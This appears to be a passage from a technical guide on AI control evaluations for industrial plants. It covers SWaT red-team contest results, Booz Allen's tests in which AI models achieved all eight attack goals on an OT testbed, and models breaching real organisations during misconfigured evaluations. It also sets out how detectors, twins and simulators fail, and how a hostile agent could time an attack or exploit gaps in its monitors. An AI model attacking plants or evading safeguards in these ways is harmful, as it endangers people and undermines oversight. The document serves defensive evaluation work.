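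| Test | Attacks | Caught by the version in the controllers | Caught by the version at the historian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests | 37 | 33 (89%) | – |
| 2016 contest | 18 | 10 (56%) | – |
| 2017 contest | 31 | 21 (68%) | 24 (77%) |

The detector did worse against outsiders than against its own developers, and Adepu and Mathur attribute the difference to the kinds of attack the outsiders used. The 2017 results support this. The version in the controllers detected 14 of 16 attacks on the physical process (88 per cent, almost the same as in the developers' tests) but only 7 of 15 attacks on data. Likewise, six of the eight attacks it missed in 2016 caused no physical disturbance while the judges were watching.

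The version at the historian did better because it caught three attacks on the archived data that could not be detected from inside the controllers. The two versions would have scored equally in a process simulation that gave every monitor the plant's true state. To compare safeguards that get their data from different places, an evaluator needs at least an emulated network with separate data paths.

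Neither version detected any of four brief attacks on the link between the instruments and the controllers. During the few seconds each attack lasted, the controllers kept working from stored readings, so the detectors registered no anomaly. Because this behaviour comes from the controllers, a hardware-in-the-loop rig with the same model of controller would probably have revealed it without any water.

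The judges recorded only successful attacks, so the contest did not measure the attack success rate or the false alarm rate during the event. A control evaluation has to log failed attacks too, because its main result is the share of attempts that end in harm. The sample was also small. Even if the 18 attacks in 2016 had been independent, detecting 10 of them would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 31 to 78 per cent.

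Collecting more data on a plant like this is slow. Teams have to take turns to avoid interfering with each other, and a laboratory engineer and judges must be present throughout. After each team's turn, an operator restored the network, the water process, the valves and pumps, and the servers. The six teams in 2016 had 18 hours to attack the plant and scored 18 attacks. At that pace, 300 attempts would take 300 hours, compared with 25 hours on the tank rig. The 2017 teams scored 31 attacks in 10 hours, but they had already used 40 hours of plant time to prepare.

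The 2016 contest also allows a rough comparison of simulated and real performance, because the same six teams attacked the emulated plant online and then SWaT itself. The online round included five challenges on the emulated plant. Three teams solved four or five of them, and went on to score between 104 and 477 points on SWaT. The other three solved two or fewer and scored between 642 and 688. (This assumes that Antonioli and colleagues number the teams the same way in both rounds.)

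Six teams are too few to establish a pattern, and the live round allowed physical access, which may have rewarded different skills. But an evaluator who picks a red team by its simulator results should not assume that it will also be the best team on the plant. One attack team said that assumptions it had formed online were wrong on SWaT, and the organisers accepted that the simulation's simplifications might have misled some participants.

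### Moving the contest to a digital twin

The contest continued as the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, and part of it moved into software. The 2020 edition still took place on SWaT, with 16 outside attack teams and 5 commercial defence teams (iTrust, 2020). By 2023 the contest had a 48-hour first stage of 20 challenges involving controllers and a digital twin (iTrust, *CISS 2023*, 2023).

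iTrust (2026) reports that in 2025, 53 attack teams from 16 countries entered a first stage with more than 60 challenges, including a digital twin. The ten best teams then had four hours each on the physical testbeds. This took 40 hours of plant time, compared with the 212 hours that all 53 teams would have needed. A control evaluation can save plant time in the same way, by searching for attacks in software and testing only the most promising ones on hardware. However, this method misses attacks that work only on the plant.

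The final had strict rules to protect the equipment. iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) required each team to declare its objective, explain how it would launch the attack and wait for a judge's approval. A hostile AI would not announce its attacks, so in a control evaluation the judges should see the declaration but the blue team should not.

On a twin, defenders can act on an attack as well as raise alarms, without risk to equipment even if they make the situation worse. For testing whether safeguards prevent harm, this is a big advantage over the passive defence at the SWaT contest. At a training day in the US state of Georgia in October 2025, iTrust's staff attacked a cyber twin of a water-treatment plant while people from the water industry practised detecting the attacks, responding and recovering. iTrust (2024) also supplied an industrial digital twin for Locked Shields, an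 international cyber-defence exercise in which blue teams defended it against a red team.

It is less clear whether detection works equally well on a twin. iTrust gives no detection rates for the 2025 contest or the training day to compare with the 21 of 31 attacks detected on SWaT in 2017. An evaluator with access to both a plant and its twin could replay the same attacks on each and compare the alarms one by one.

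### Booz Allen's tests with AI attackers

The attackers in the SWaT contest were people, but in October 2026 Booz Allen, a US technology and defence contractor, reported tests in which AI models attacked an isolated industrial testbed in Virginia. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the testbed as a stand-in for a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The models reached all eight objectives. In the fastest advance the article reports, a model was working in the control zone a little over 16 minutes after it broke through the outer defences. The test rules required the models to wait for human approval before causing any physical effect.

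The tests are good evidence that attack routes existed on that testbed and that AI models could find them, but they don't give a success rate. Booz Allen set the objectives, and Help Net Security doesn't name the models or say how many attempts they needed, so a model that reached an objective may have failed many times first. The models also started outside the network. An AI agent that operates a plant would already be inside the control zone, so the 16 minutes don't apply to it.

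On the real equipment, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. A simulator that executed every valid command would have recorded both attempts as immediate successes.

Human approval protects the testbed, but it can distort a control evaluation by adding a safeguard that the plant may not have. If the approver refuses a command because it would overflow a tank, the evaluator should record the command as one that would have gone through and use a simulator to work out what it would have done. If human approval is also one of the safeguards under test, that approval should come from a different person who doesn't know which commands are attacks.

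### Real equipment from a different plant

SWaT and Booz Allen's testbed contain real equipment, but most evaluators have to judge a different plant, and a difference in scale alone can change a result. *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (Adepu, Palleti and colleagues, 2019) describes WADI, another iTrust testbed, as a scaled-down version of a city's water network. WADI has 103 sensors and actuators, two raw-water tanks of 2,500 litres each, a supply of 10 US gallons (38 litres) a minute, and a preset pattern of demand.

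At that rate, filling the last quarter of one of WADI's raw-water tanks would take more than 16 minutes. The last quarter of the hazardous-liquid tank, from 3.0 m to 4.0 m, takes 200 seconds. A reviewer who needs ten minutes would therefore prevent an overflow on WADI but act far too late at the larger tank. The WADI test would wrongly suggest that the reviewer is fast enough for the plant, even though everything in the test is real.

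A simulator of the plant where the AI will be deployed is sometimes a better choice than real equipment from a different plant. In a software setting, Olmo, Zhang and Tracy (*Simulated Control Evaluations*, 2026) found that simulated tests on the deployment's own tasks predicted safety with an error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for attacks executed in a different setting.

An evaluator can also test different parts of the claim in different environments. A hardware rig with the same controller model as the plant can show how the controller treats missing readings. Once engineers have checked a simulator of the plant's own tank against measurements, it can show how much time the reviewer has. Neither needs a complete working plant. But a fault may appear only when the parts work together, so at least a few runs should connect the real controller to the simulated tank.

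### Destroying a spare

Testers have occasionally damaged real equipment on purpose. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory used remote commands to wreck a large diesel generator, which showed that digital commands could destroy heavy machinery. A simulation would have been less convincing because a sceptic could have attributed the damage to an error in the model.

One destroyed generator is weak evidence about how often an attack would work. An attack with a 5 per cent success rate has a 5 per cent chance of working on the first try, so one success in one attempt rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates below 5 per cent. Measuring the rate more precisely would require repeating the attack on more generators.

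Most control evaluations don't need a destructive test like this. They check whether the safeguards would stop a dangerous command, and engineers often know well enough what the command would do if it got through, such as make a tank overflow. Destroying a spare makes sense when engineers disagree about the physical consequence, the claim depends on it, and a scaled or harmless version of the test would not resolve the disagreement.

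### Keeping the attacks inside the test

Some digital twins receive data from their plant and also send settings back to it in normal use. If the tank's twin does this, an attack on the twin could start the real pump.

Before the first attack, the evaluator should disconnect the twin from the plant or install hardware that physically allows data to flow only from the plant to the twin. Software permissions are a weaker barrier because red teams are good at finding mistakes in them. Someone should then try to send a harmless command from the test machines to the plant and confirm that it doesn't arrive.

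Disconnecting the twin also makes the results easier to compare. If the twin keeps updating, one attack might start with the level at 2.9 m and the next at 3.1 m, which changes the time to overflow by 40 seconds at full flow. With a frozen copy, every attack starts from the same state unless the evaluator chooses a different starting level.

Evaluators have made mistakes with isolation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. On a network connected to a plant, a similar mistake could let a model move equipment.

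Physical testbeds also need limits on access. For the 2025 final, iTrust kept the teams' remote accounts disabled by default, enabled them 15 minutes before each session and disabled them 5 minutes after it ended. The attack machines had internet access, which helps human contestants who need to look things up or download tools, but it also gives an AI attacker a way to reach systems outside the test. An evaluator can put the reference material and tools on a local server instead.

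The records also need protection, because a red team that can edit the log of tank levels can hide an overflow. At the 2016 contest, one of the detection systems ran on equipment isolated from the plant's network, so the attackers had no direct access to it. The evaluator's own log should always be isolated in this way. But a monitor under test should be on the plant's network if it will be there in deployment, so that the red team can try to interfere with it.

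## Checking the simulator against the real plant

After choosing a simulator, an evaluator needs to know how closely it matches the plant. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks that the equations describe the plant well enough for the intended use. For example, a programmer can fix a tank simulator that multiplies where it should divide, but correcting a wrong pump flow requires a measurement from the plant.

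NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew partly out of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It requires engineers to do both checks and to record the range of inputs over which each one succeeded. It covers what they have to establish about a model and leaves the methods to guides for particular disciplines, such as ASME V&V 10, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for solid mechanics.

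### Solving the equations correctly

NASA divides verification into a check of the code and a check of the solution. The code check tests whether the program contains everything in its design and nothing else. This is easy for the tank, because its equation is simple enough to solve by hand. With the pump at full flow and nothing leaving, the level must rise from 3.0 m to 3.8 m in 160 seconds. If the simulated level takes 160 minutes, someone has probably entered the flow per second instead of per minute.

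The solution check looks for numerical error, such as that from advancing time in steps. Suppose the program updates the level once a minute and then checks the trip. An attack that starts at 3.1 m takes the level to 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0 m, so the program skips past the trip at 3.8 m and reports an overflow. The equation predicts no overflow, and the plant would not have one either. With steps of a tenth of a second, the trip acts at most a tenth of a second late, which adds at most half a millimetre to the level.

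NASA expects a solution check each time someone uses the model. This is good advice for a control evaluation because a red team may send commands that no ordinary user would, such as switching the pump on and off within a single time step, so a time step short enough for training operators may be too long for testing attacks.

### Comparing each channel with measurements

Validation starts with a list of channels, the separate parts of the plant's behaviour that the simulator must reproduce for the claim to hold. Singh and colleagues require evidence for each channel, so a month of excellent agreement on pump flow does not validate the simulated level sensor. The table applies their recommended comparisons to the tank.

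| Channel | What to compare | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Process response | Simulated and measured rise in level at several pump settings | The largest difference, and the levels and flows covered |
| Actuators | Simulated and measured time for the pump to stop or a valve to close | Every measured time, and the condition of the equipment |
| Sensors | The sensor's reading and an independent measurement of the level, including near 3.8 m | Bias, scatter, and any history of sticking |
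| Timing | Simulated and measured delay from command to response, under normal computer load | The full spread of delays, including missed deadlines |
| Network | Messages captured on the plant and on the emulated network | Lost, late or reordered messages, and their effect on the level |

Before comparing the simulator's numbers with the plant's, engineers should check that the simulator has the right parts. NASA calls this conceptual validation and gives no credit for measurements without it. For the tank, someone should walk along the pipes and look for a second feed or a vent that the simulator omits.

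The residual error is the difference that remains after engineers have tuned the simulator. If the simulated level rises at 5.0 mm a second and the real one at 4.8, the gap grows to 32 mm over a 160-second attack. The evaluator should keep that figure, along with the measurement conditions, because it is needed to bound the final harm rate.

Tuning can also hide a mistake. Suppose again that the simulator omits a steady draw of 0.02 cubic metres a second from the tank. At full pump flow the real level rises at 3 mm a second, and an engineer who doesn't know about the draw can make the simulator fit this data perfectly by lowering its pump flow from 0.05 to 0.03 cubic metres a second. But if the agent closes the outlet that carries the draw, the real level will rise at 5 mm a second and reach the rim from 3.0 m in 200 seconds, while the simulator predicts 333 seconds. Validation therefore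 needs data that the engineers did not use for tuning, preferably from a run under different conditions.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that robot engineers need extensive experiments to find values for joint friction, rotor inertia and control delay, and that values found for one simulator may not transfer exactly to another. An evaluator who moves a robot test to a faster simulator should therefore repeat the comparison with the hardware, even if the settings file is the same.

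The evaluator also has to decide what counts as agreement. NASA's minimum is some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the simulated and measured results, which is a weak test if the measurements are poor. A simulated valve that closes in 9 to 11 seconds would pass against a real valve known only to close in 10 to 110 seconds. NASA also requires the project to record its acceptance criteria. For the tank, a useful criterion is the largest error that would not change the answer about whether it overflows.

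The last step is to record the domain of validity, the range of states and commands over which someone has checked the simulator against measurements. Each output can have its own domain. For example, the simulated level might be accurate up to 3.7 m, while the simulated sensor has been compared with the real one only up to 3.2 m. The record should also include the pump and controller program used in the comparison.

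### The closing time of one valve

Suppose the tank's trip closes a valve on the inlet pipe instead of cutting power to the pump. If the flow falls steadily to zero over $T$ seconds, its average during that time is half of full flow, so the level rises by half of 5 mm each second:

$$h_{\text{peak}} = 3.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.005)\,T = 3.8 + 0.0025\,T$$

Suppose the simulator uses a valve closing time of 10 seconds, taken from the manufacturer's data sheet. The simulated level peaks at 3.825 m and nothing spills, however many attacks the red team runs. But if corrosion has slowed the real valve so that it takes more than 80 seconds to close, the level passes 4.0 m. Every attack that reaches the trip at full flow then causes an overflow, which the evaluation would miss even after 10,000 simulated runs.

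Normal operating data may never show how long the trip valve takes to close, because the valve stays open while operators keep the tank level between 2.8 and 3.2 m. A digital twin could match ten years of readings from the tank and still contain no information about the closing time.

A sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to find out which ones drive the result, can miss the problem too if it varies every input by the same percentage. Raising the pump flow by 10 per cent raises the simulated peak by 2.5 mm, and so does raising the valve's closing time by 10 per cent, so both look unimportant. But the closing time could be wrong by much more. Operators would soon notice a pump that delivered eight times its rated flow, but a valve that took eight times as long to close would go unnoticed until the trip acted. The evaluator should vary each number over its plausible range in the plant.

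The 80-second limit also assumes that flow falls in a straight line as the valve closes. Some valves pass most of their flow until they are nearly shut. In the worst case, with full flow until the last moment, the level rises by 5 mm for each second of closing and the limit falls to 40 seconds. The level also rises at the full rate during any delay before the valve starts to move. A 10-second delay uses 50 mm of the 200 mm between the trip and the rim, which leaves 60 seconds for a steady closing.

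The direct remedy is to time the valve as it closes fully, ideally with liquid flowing. Many plants test such valves by moving them only partway so that production can continue, which shows that the valve can move but not how long it takes to shut. A full test usually has to wait for a planned shutdown, and its result becomes less reliable as the valve ages.

If nobody can time the valve before the evaluation, the evaluator can still report that the trip prevents an overflow from this pump if the valve is fully shut less than 40 seconds after the level reaches 3.8 m. This limit holds no matter how the flow falls as the valve closes. The maintenance team can also test the valve against it, which makes the result more useful than a harm rate of zero that depends on a data sheet.

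### Grades for normal operation

NASA grades the evidence for a model's validity from 0 to 4. Level 1 requires a sound conceptual model, and level 2 requires agreement with measurements from a representative system on at least some important outputs. Level 4 requires agreement on every output with measurements from the real system that span the whole domain of operation. A higher-fidelity model that itself meets level 4 can stand in for the real system. NASA doesn't say which level is high enough, because that depends on the decision and how much the model influences it.

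NASA's highest grade, Level 4, applies to the domain of operation, which NASA defines as the conditions in which the system has run or is intended to run. For the tank, that could mean levels from 2.8 to 3.2 m. A hostile agent would try to leave that range, so a simulator could earn Level 4 without being checked in the states that an attack would reach. For a control evaluation, the measurements should span the states that the red team can reach. For example, engineers could fill the tank to 3.9 m with water and check the level sensor there.

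NASA requires results from outside the checked range to carry a warning that gives the type of limit exceeded, how far the run exceeded it, and the likely consequences for the result. Almost every successful attack on the tank would need this warning, since the rim is 0.8 m above the highest normal level. A result with the warning can still be useful. The equation for the level should still hold at 4.0 m, and the evaluator can say so while noting that nobody has checked the sensor there.

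SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, proposes a similar scheme with a qualitative credibility level that engineers can use to explain a simulation to decision-makers. NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard, which is relevant to digital twins that include learned parts.

### The tank at Buncefield

In December 2005 a real storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, overflowed after both its gauge and its independent trip failed. *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, explains how it happened.

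On the evening of 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and set off three alarms as the level rose. An independent high-level switch, set above those alarms, was meant to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm.

At 03:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. The display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling, and none of the three alarms sounded because the reading never reached their trigger levels. The switch did not work either. By 05:37, petrol was spilling from vents in the tank's roof.

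The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of its travel and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in a contractor. They didn't record these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened. An evaluator who built a sensor model from the log, without asking the supervisors on shift, would have missed the gauge's most important fault. Adding a few millimetres of random noise to the simulated reading would not have reproduced it, because a stuck gauge keeps giving the same reading when the true level changes.

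Gauge software can catch some of these failures. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, the software at Buncefield could raise an alarm if a level did not move as expected. Nobody seems to have set up this alarm correctly for Tank 912 that night. A simulator based on the software's manual would therefore have included a safeguard that the plant lacked in practice.

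The independent switch failed because the contractor's staff left a padlock off its test lever. Technicians moved this lever during periodic tests, and the padlock had to hold it in its working position afterwards. The staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position after a test or could fall into it.

An evaluator who had watched the test could have seen the switch work and modelled a working switch in the simulator. To validate a trip, someone has to check how it behaves during the test and what state the technicians leave it in afterwards. They should also check how often it is out of service. In early April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a replacement until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank on the site ran for at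 least nine months without a switch.

The flow into the tank was uncertain too. Shortly before the explosion, the rate in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Their screen also showed an emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had connected it. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that even with a working button, the valves might have taken several minutes to close. If they had closed steadily over three minutes, 13.75 cubic metres would have entered the tank during that time at the lower flow, and 22.5 at the higher one. A simulator that used the old flow and closed the valves instantly would have made two errors, both understating how much entered the tank.

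The control room supervisors also differed from the ideal reviewer that a simulator might assume. Their display could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. Eight supervisors each used the alarm levels in their own way, and they sometimes filled tanks past the higher alarms when storage space was tight. A simulator that assumes an operator responds to every alarm within a minute would need observations of real shifts to support that assumption.

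As the petrol spilled, a white vapour cloud spread in the still air until it was about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and alerted the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the pump for the firefighting water. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because of a spark from the pump. By then more than 250,000 litres had escaped.

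Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire involved more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The walls around the tanks, meant to contain spills, leaked at their joints, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

### Predicting what a spill will do

The explosion was much more severe than engineers could reasonably have expected at the time. Investigators estimated from the damage that pressures in car parks beside the depot had reached 700 to 1,000 millibars above normal. A method then in use would have predicted 20 to 50 millibars in such open areas, which was too low by a factor of at least 14.

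Researchers later put much of the blame on trees and bushes along the lanes beside the depot. Dense branches speed up a flame by stirring the gas and giving the flame a larger surface, and a faster flame produces a higher pressure. Researchers still disagree about whether the flame became a detonation, in which a shock wave ignites the gas as it travels. The cloud was also larger than evaporation from a pool would explain, because petrol falling from the roof broke into droplets that evaporated quickly and mixed with air on the way down.

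Anyone with the correct flow and level could have calculated when Tank 912 would overflow, so the explosion model's failure does not affect an evaluator who counts overflows as the harm. An evaluator who makes claims about injuries or damage also needs a model of how the vapour spreads and perhaps one of how it burns. An ordinary plant has no data for checking either model.

Engineers validate dispersion models, which calculate how a gas spreads, against field trials in which they release a hazardous substance at a remote site and measure where it goes. In the Jack Rabbit II trials of 2015 and 2016, researchers released several tonnes of chlorine at a time at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. They recorded concentrations downwind and compared them with the models' predictions.

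Agreement is usually much looser than for a tank level. A common measure is the fraction of predictions within a factor of two of the measured concentration:

$$\text{FAC2} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } 0.5 \le C_{\text{predicted}}/C_{\text{measured}} \le 2}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A common criterion accepts a model if at least half of its predictions are within a factor of two of the measured values. If the measured value is 100 units, any prediction from 50 to 200 counts as a success, and up to half of the predictions may fall outside that range. This is reasonable for a gas cloud in changing wind, but it limits what an evaluator can conclude. Suppose people are harmed above 100 units and the model predicts 60 at the site fence. With a factor-of-two error, the true value could be 120, so the prediction doesn't show that people at the fence are safe.

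Field trials also validate a model only for conditions similar to those tested. A model that performed well for chlorine on flat desert in a steady breeze may do worse for petrol vapour among trees on a windless night. A hostile agent could choose when to act, so the evaluator should test the model in the worst weather for a release rather than in average weather.

### Forty thousand measurements of a network

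A simulated control network also needs data, and the amount can grow very quickly as the model gets more detailed. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, built a software replica of an industrial network at KTH, a university in Stockholm. The replica had three supervisory computers, two industrial controllers and two water tanks. They attacked it, recorded its traffic, and used the recordings to build a faster simulator in which a defence program learned when to reset a machine or a process.

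The defence program can't observe the attacker. In each period it receives six counts of network packets and has to infer from them how far the attack has gone. The simulator therefore needs the probability of each set of counts in each situation. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* reports that Le and Stadler collected 40,000 30-second measurements over 14 days of running time. A model of how traffic depends on the full state of the system would have needed roughly 100 million measurements, which would take about 95 years on a single replica running at the same speed.

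The definitions in the paper help explain why the number is so large. Each of the three computers can be in five states, from undiscovered by the attacker to fully inspected, and each of the two tanks in two. The attacker's previous action can be any of 11. This gives

$$5^3 \times 2^2 \times 11 = 5{,}500$$

states, and the defender has seven possible actions in each, for a total of 38,500 combinations. Some of these may never occur, but spread evenly, 40,000 measurements would provide about one for each. One set of packet counts says very little about which counts are likely.

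Le and Stadler instead estimated how traffic depends on the attacker's action alone. With 11 actions, the same data would provide about 3,600 measurements per action. This assumes that an action produces similar traffic whatever else is happening. If an attack on an already compromised network produces less traffic than the same attack on a clean one, a simulated monitor will detect it more easily than a real monitor would.

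The tank needs far less data than the network because engineers can use conservation of volume to calculate how fast the tank fills, even at levels they have never tested. Packet counts follow no comparable law, so engineers can infer little about the traffic in one state from the traffic in another. An evaluator can expect the physical process to be easier to validate than the network around it, at least when the physics is as simple as a tank filling.

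The trained defence programs then ran on the replica. Against three types of attack, the best one performed almost as well as a program that could observe the whole system, which suggests that the simplification did little harm in those cases. The simulator has still not been compared with a real plant, though Help Net Security reports that the researchers plan to test the method on an industrial testbed.

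The best program also relied on a model of how the attacker behaves. Le and Stadler did not test the program against attackers who behave differently, or study whether the model holds for other types of attack. An evaluator who used such a program as a safeguard would need to let the red team choose new attacks, and would need new traffic measurements for them.

Le and Stadler also assume that the attacker and defender act at the same moment and that every action takes effect immediately. Their model describes a tank only as normal or corrupted, leaving out the tank's level and the time a valve takes to close. The model can support a claim about whether a defence program responds to an intrusion, but a claim about overflow would need the tank equation, the measured closing time of the valve and the real delays in the network.

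## Running the red team and finding attacks that work only in the simulator

Once engineers have recorded where the simulator matches the plant, the red team can start its attacks. The harm rate depends on the rules of the exercise as well as on the safeguards, so the evaluator should publish the rules with the rate. A tank that looks well protected when the red team has one afternoon and no drawings might look poorly protected when the team has a month and the trip settings.

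### What the red team knows

The red team should know at least as much about the plant as the AI could learn by running it. An agent that has controlled a pump for a year has records of how fast the fluid level rises, which alarms operators ignore and how long reviews take at three in the morning. A red team without this information will miss attacks that the agent could find, so the measured harm rate will be too low. The easiest remedy is to give the red team the plant's manuals, drawings and logs, along with a description of the safeguards.

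The red team should not know the simulator's errors during the scored runs. A red team that reads the code and finds that the simulator omits something, such as the steady draw from the tank, can design an attack that works only in the simulator. The evaluator learns nothing about the safeguards from that attack's success. Before the scored runs, a separate group can study the code to fix errors and list real hazards that the simulator leaves out.

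Secrecy only helps so much, because a red team that gets a score after each attempt can find the errors by trial and error.

### How many attempts it gets

More attempts let the red team refine its attacks but also give it more chances to stumble on a simulator error. In the plant, a hostile AI might get only one attempt, because people would investigate a failure, but it could plan that attempt for months. A reasonable compromise is to let the red team practise as much as it likes, then freeze its attack policy and score it on new runs. Each scored run must start fresh to count as a separate trial.

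The evaluator should also record whether anyone would have noticed each failed attempt. If an attack works 20 per cent of the time and failures go unnoticed, an agent that tries it ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If the first failure gets the agent shut down, the probability stays at 20 per cent.

### Whether people respond in real time

If human operators take part, the simulator has to run in real time. At 200 seconds each, 300 attacks would take about 17 hours. But operators who face an attack every few minutes will expect the next one and react faster than they would during an ordinary shift. Hiding one attack in each four-hour shift would make their reactions more realistic, but 300 attacks would then take 1,200 hours.

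It takes less work to measure response times in a modest number of live shifts and feed them into a fast simulation. If operators took longer than 200 seconds in 12 of 40 live shifts, 30 per cent of full-flow attacks would get past them in the simulation. With 40 shifts, the true figure could plausibly be from about 17 to 47 per cent, and only more live shifts would narrow that range. A hostile agent could also wait for a shift change or an unrelated alarm, so some of the live shifts should include those.

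### What the blue team doesn't see

People on the blue team should not know which shifts contain an attack, when it begins or what it targets. If they do, they will catch attacks they would otherwise miss, and the measured harm rate will be too low.

The people who design the safeguards need to see some attacks to improve their designs. The evaluator can give them the logs of half the attack policies and keep the other half for scoring. If the harm rate is 2 per cent on the attacks they studied and 15 per cent on the others, they have fitted the safeguards to the attacks they saw.

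The blue team should commit to its safeguards before the red team attacks them, because a deployed agent could observe the safeguards and adapt to them. A blue team that can adjust a monitor after seeing the final attack has an advantage it won't have in the plant.

### Why a search finds the simulator's errors

A red team keeps the attacks that score well, but an attack can score well either because it would work in the plant or because the simulator is wrong in its favour. Selecting attacks by score therefore tends to overestimate how well they would work in the plant. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of overestimate simulation optimisation bias. They were concerned with robots that learn to move in a simulator, where the learning program exploits flawed physics and can produce behaviour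 that damages the real machine.

The bias appears even if the simulator's errors are as likely to hurt an attack as to help it. Suppose two attacks each work 20 per cent of the time in the plant, and the simulator independently gives each a success rate of either 15 or 25 per cent with equal chance. At least one attack gets 25 per cent in three cases out of four, so the higher of the two simulated rates averages 22.5 per cent, above the true rate of 20.

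Muratore and colleagues define the bias as

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $\theta$ is a policy and $J(\theta)$ is its expected score over the range of physical parameters, such as masses and friction, that the real system might have. $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is its average score in $n$ simulators with parameters drawn at random from that range. The left-hand term is the score of the policy that appears best, and the right-hand term is the highest expected score of any policy. In the example with two attacks, these terms are 22.5 and 20 per cent, so the bias is 2.5 percentage points.

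The bias grows with the number of attacks the red team tries. Suppose it tries 100 attack policies that all have a true success rate of 20 per cent, and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the attack that scores highest in the simulator appears to succeed about 20 + 2.5 × 5 = 32.5 per cent of the time.

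The table gives the same calculation for other search sizes. Its last column is for a blue team that tries different safeguard settings, each of which truly lets 20 per cent of attacks through.

| Options tried | Best attack appears to succeed | Best safeguard appears to let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.7% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.2% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 39.3% | 0.7% |

Running the winning attack more times will not lower its 32.5 per cent score, because more runs reduce only chance error. If the red team had run each policy only 64 times, chance would also have spread the scores by about 5 points, and new runs of the winning attack would remove the error due to chance.

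The search is still worth doing when some attacks are better than others. Suppose the true success rates also vary around 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Of 100 attacks, the one with the highest measured rate then has, on average, a measured rate of 37.7 per cent and a true rate of 28.9 per cent, so about half of its measured lead over the average attack is real.

These figures assume many small, independent errors. If the simulator overstates every attack's success rate by 5 points, searching adds no further bias. A few large errors can distort the result more. If one of the 100 policies exploits a bug that makes it succeed every time, a thorough search will pick that policy.

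To remedy this, Muratore and colleagues randomise the simulator's parameters, so that a policy has to do well in many versions of the physics. If the red team averages each attack's score over 25 versions with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error falls from 5 points to 1, and the best of 100 attacks appears to succeed 22.5 per cent of the time. Their result covers parameters that the engineers know about and can vary, so averaging doesn't help if all 25 versions omit the same vent.

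### Tuning safeguards in the same simulator

A blue team that tunes its safeguards in a faulty simulator makes the opposite error and judges the plant safer than it is. It keeps the settings that let the fewest simulated attacks through, including those that look good only because the simulator is wrong. In the table, the best-scoring of 100 equally weak safeguards appears to let through 7.5 per cent of attacks but actually lets through 20 per cent.

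In the earlier example of a trip that closes an inlet valve, the simulated valve takes 10 seconds to close. Operators complain about needless shutdowns, so the blue team looks for the highest trip level that never causes an overflow. They choose 3.95 m, where the simulated level peaks at 3.975 m. If the real valve takes 40 seconds, the level peaks at 4.05 m and the tank overflows. At the old setting of 3.8 m, the level would have peaked at 3.9 m, so the tuning removed the margin that would have prevented the overflow.

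The evaluator can't rely on the two biases to cancel, because no red-team attack will overflow the tank at the new setting as long as the simulated valve closes in 10 seconds. The evaluator should therefore score the final safeguards on a version of the simulator that the blue team hasn't seen, with different plausible values for the valve, pump and sensors. If the blue team sees that score and tunes the safeguards again, the evaluator needs another version.

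### A robot that almost never fell in its learned simulator

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Joyjeet Singh, 2026) describes, with measurements, a search that ended where the simulator was wrong. The simulator, called the Robotic World Model, is a neural network that predicts how ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, will move. The network feeds each prediction back in as its next input, so it can produce whole runs, called imagined episodes, without physics equations. A learning program then uses these episodes to train a walking policy, the rule that chooses the robot's joint commands.

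Singh rebuilt the network and trained it on the recording its developers had released, which has 10,000 rows (200 seconds of walking) and no falls. Policies trained inside three of the rebuilt simulators scored better there than a policy trained inside the developers' released model. In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes.

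"Physics" here means another simulator. Singh built a model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and ran nothing on a real ANYmal D. The recording also came from a simulator. The result therefore shows that two simulators gave very different results. There is good reason to trust the MuJoCo one more on this point, because the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there when it ran the developers' own policy.

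The failed policies had moved outside the conditions that the recording covered. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy. The network also had no examples of a fall to learn from. Even when Singh gave it the robot's true motion just before a fall, it predicted the fall in at most 12 per cent of cases.
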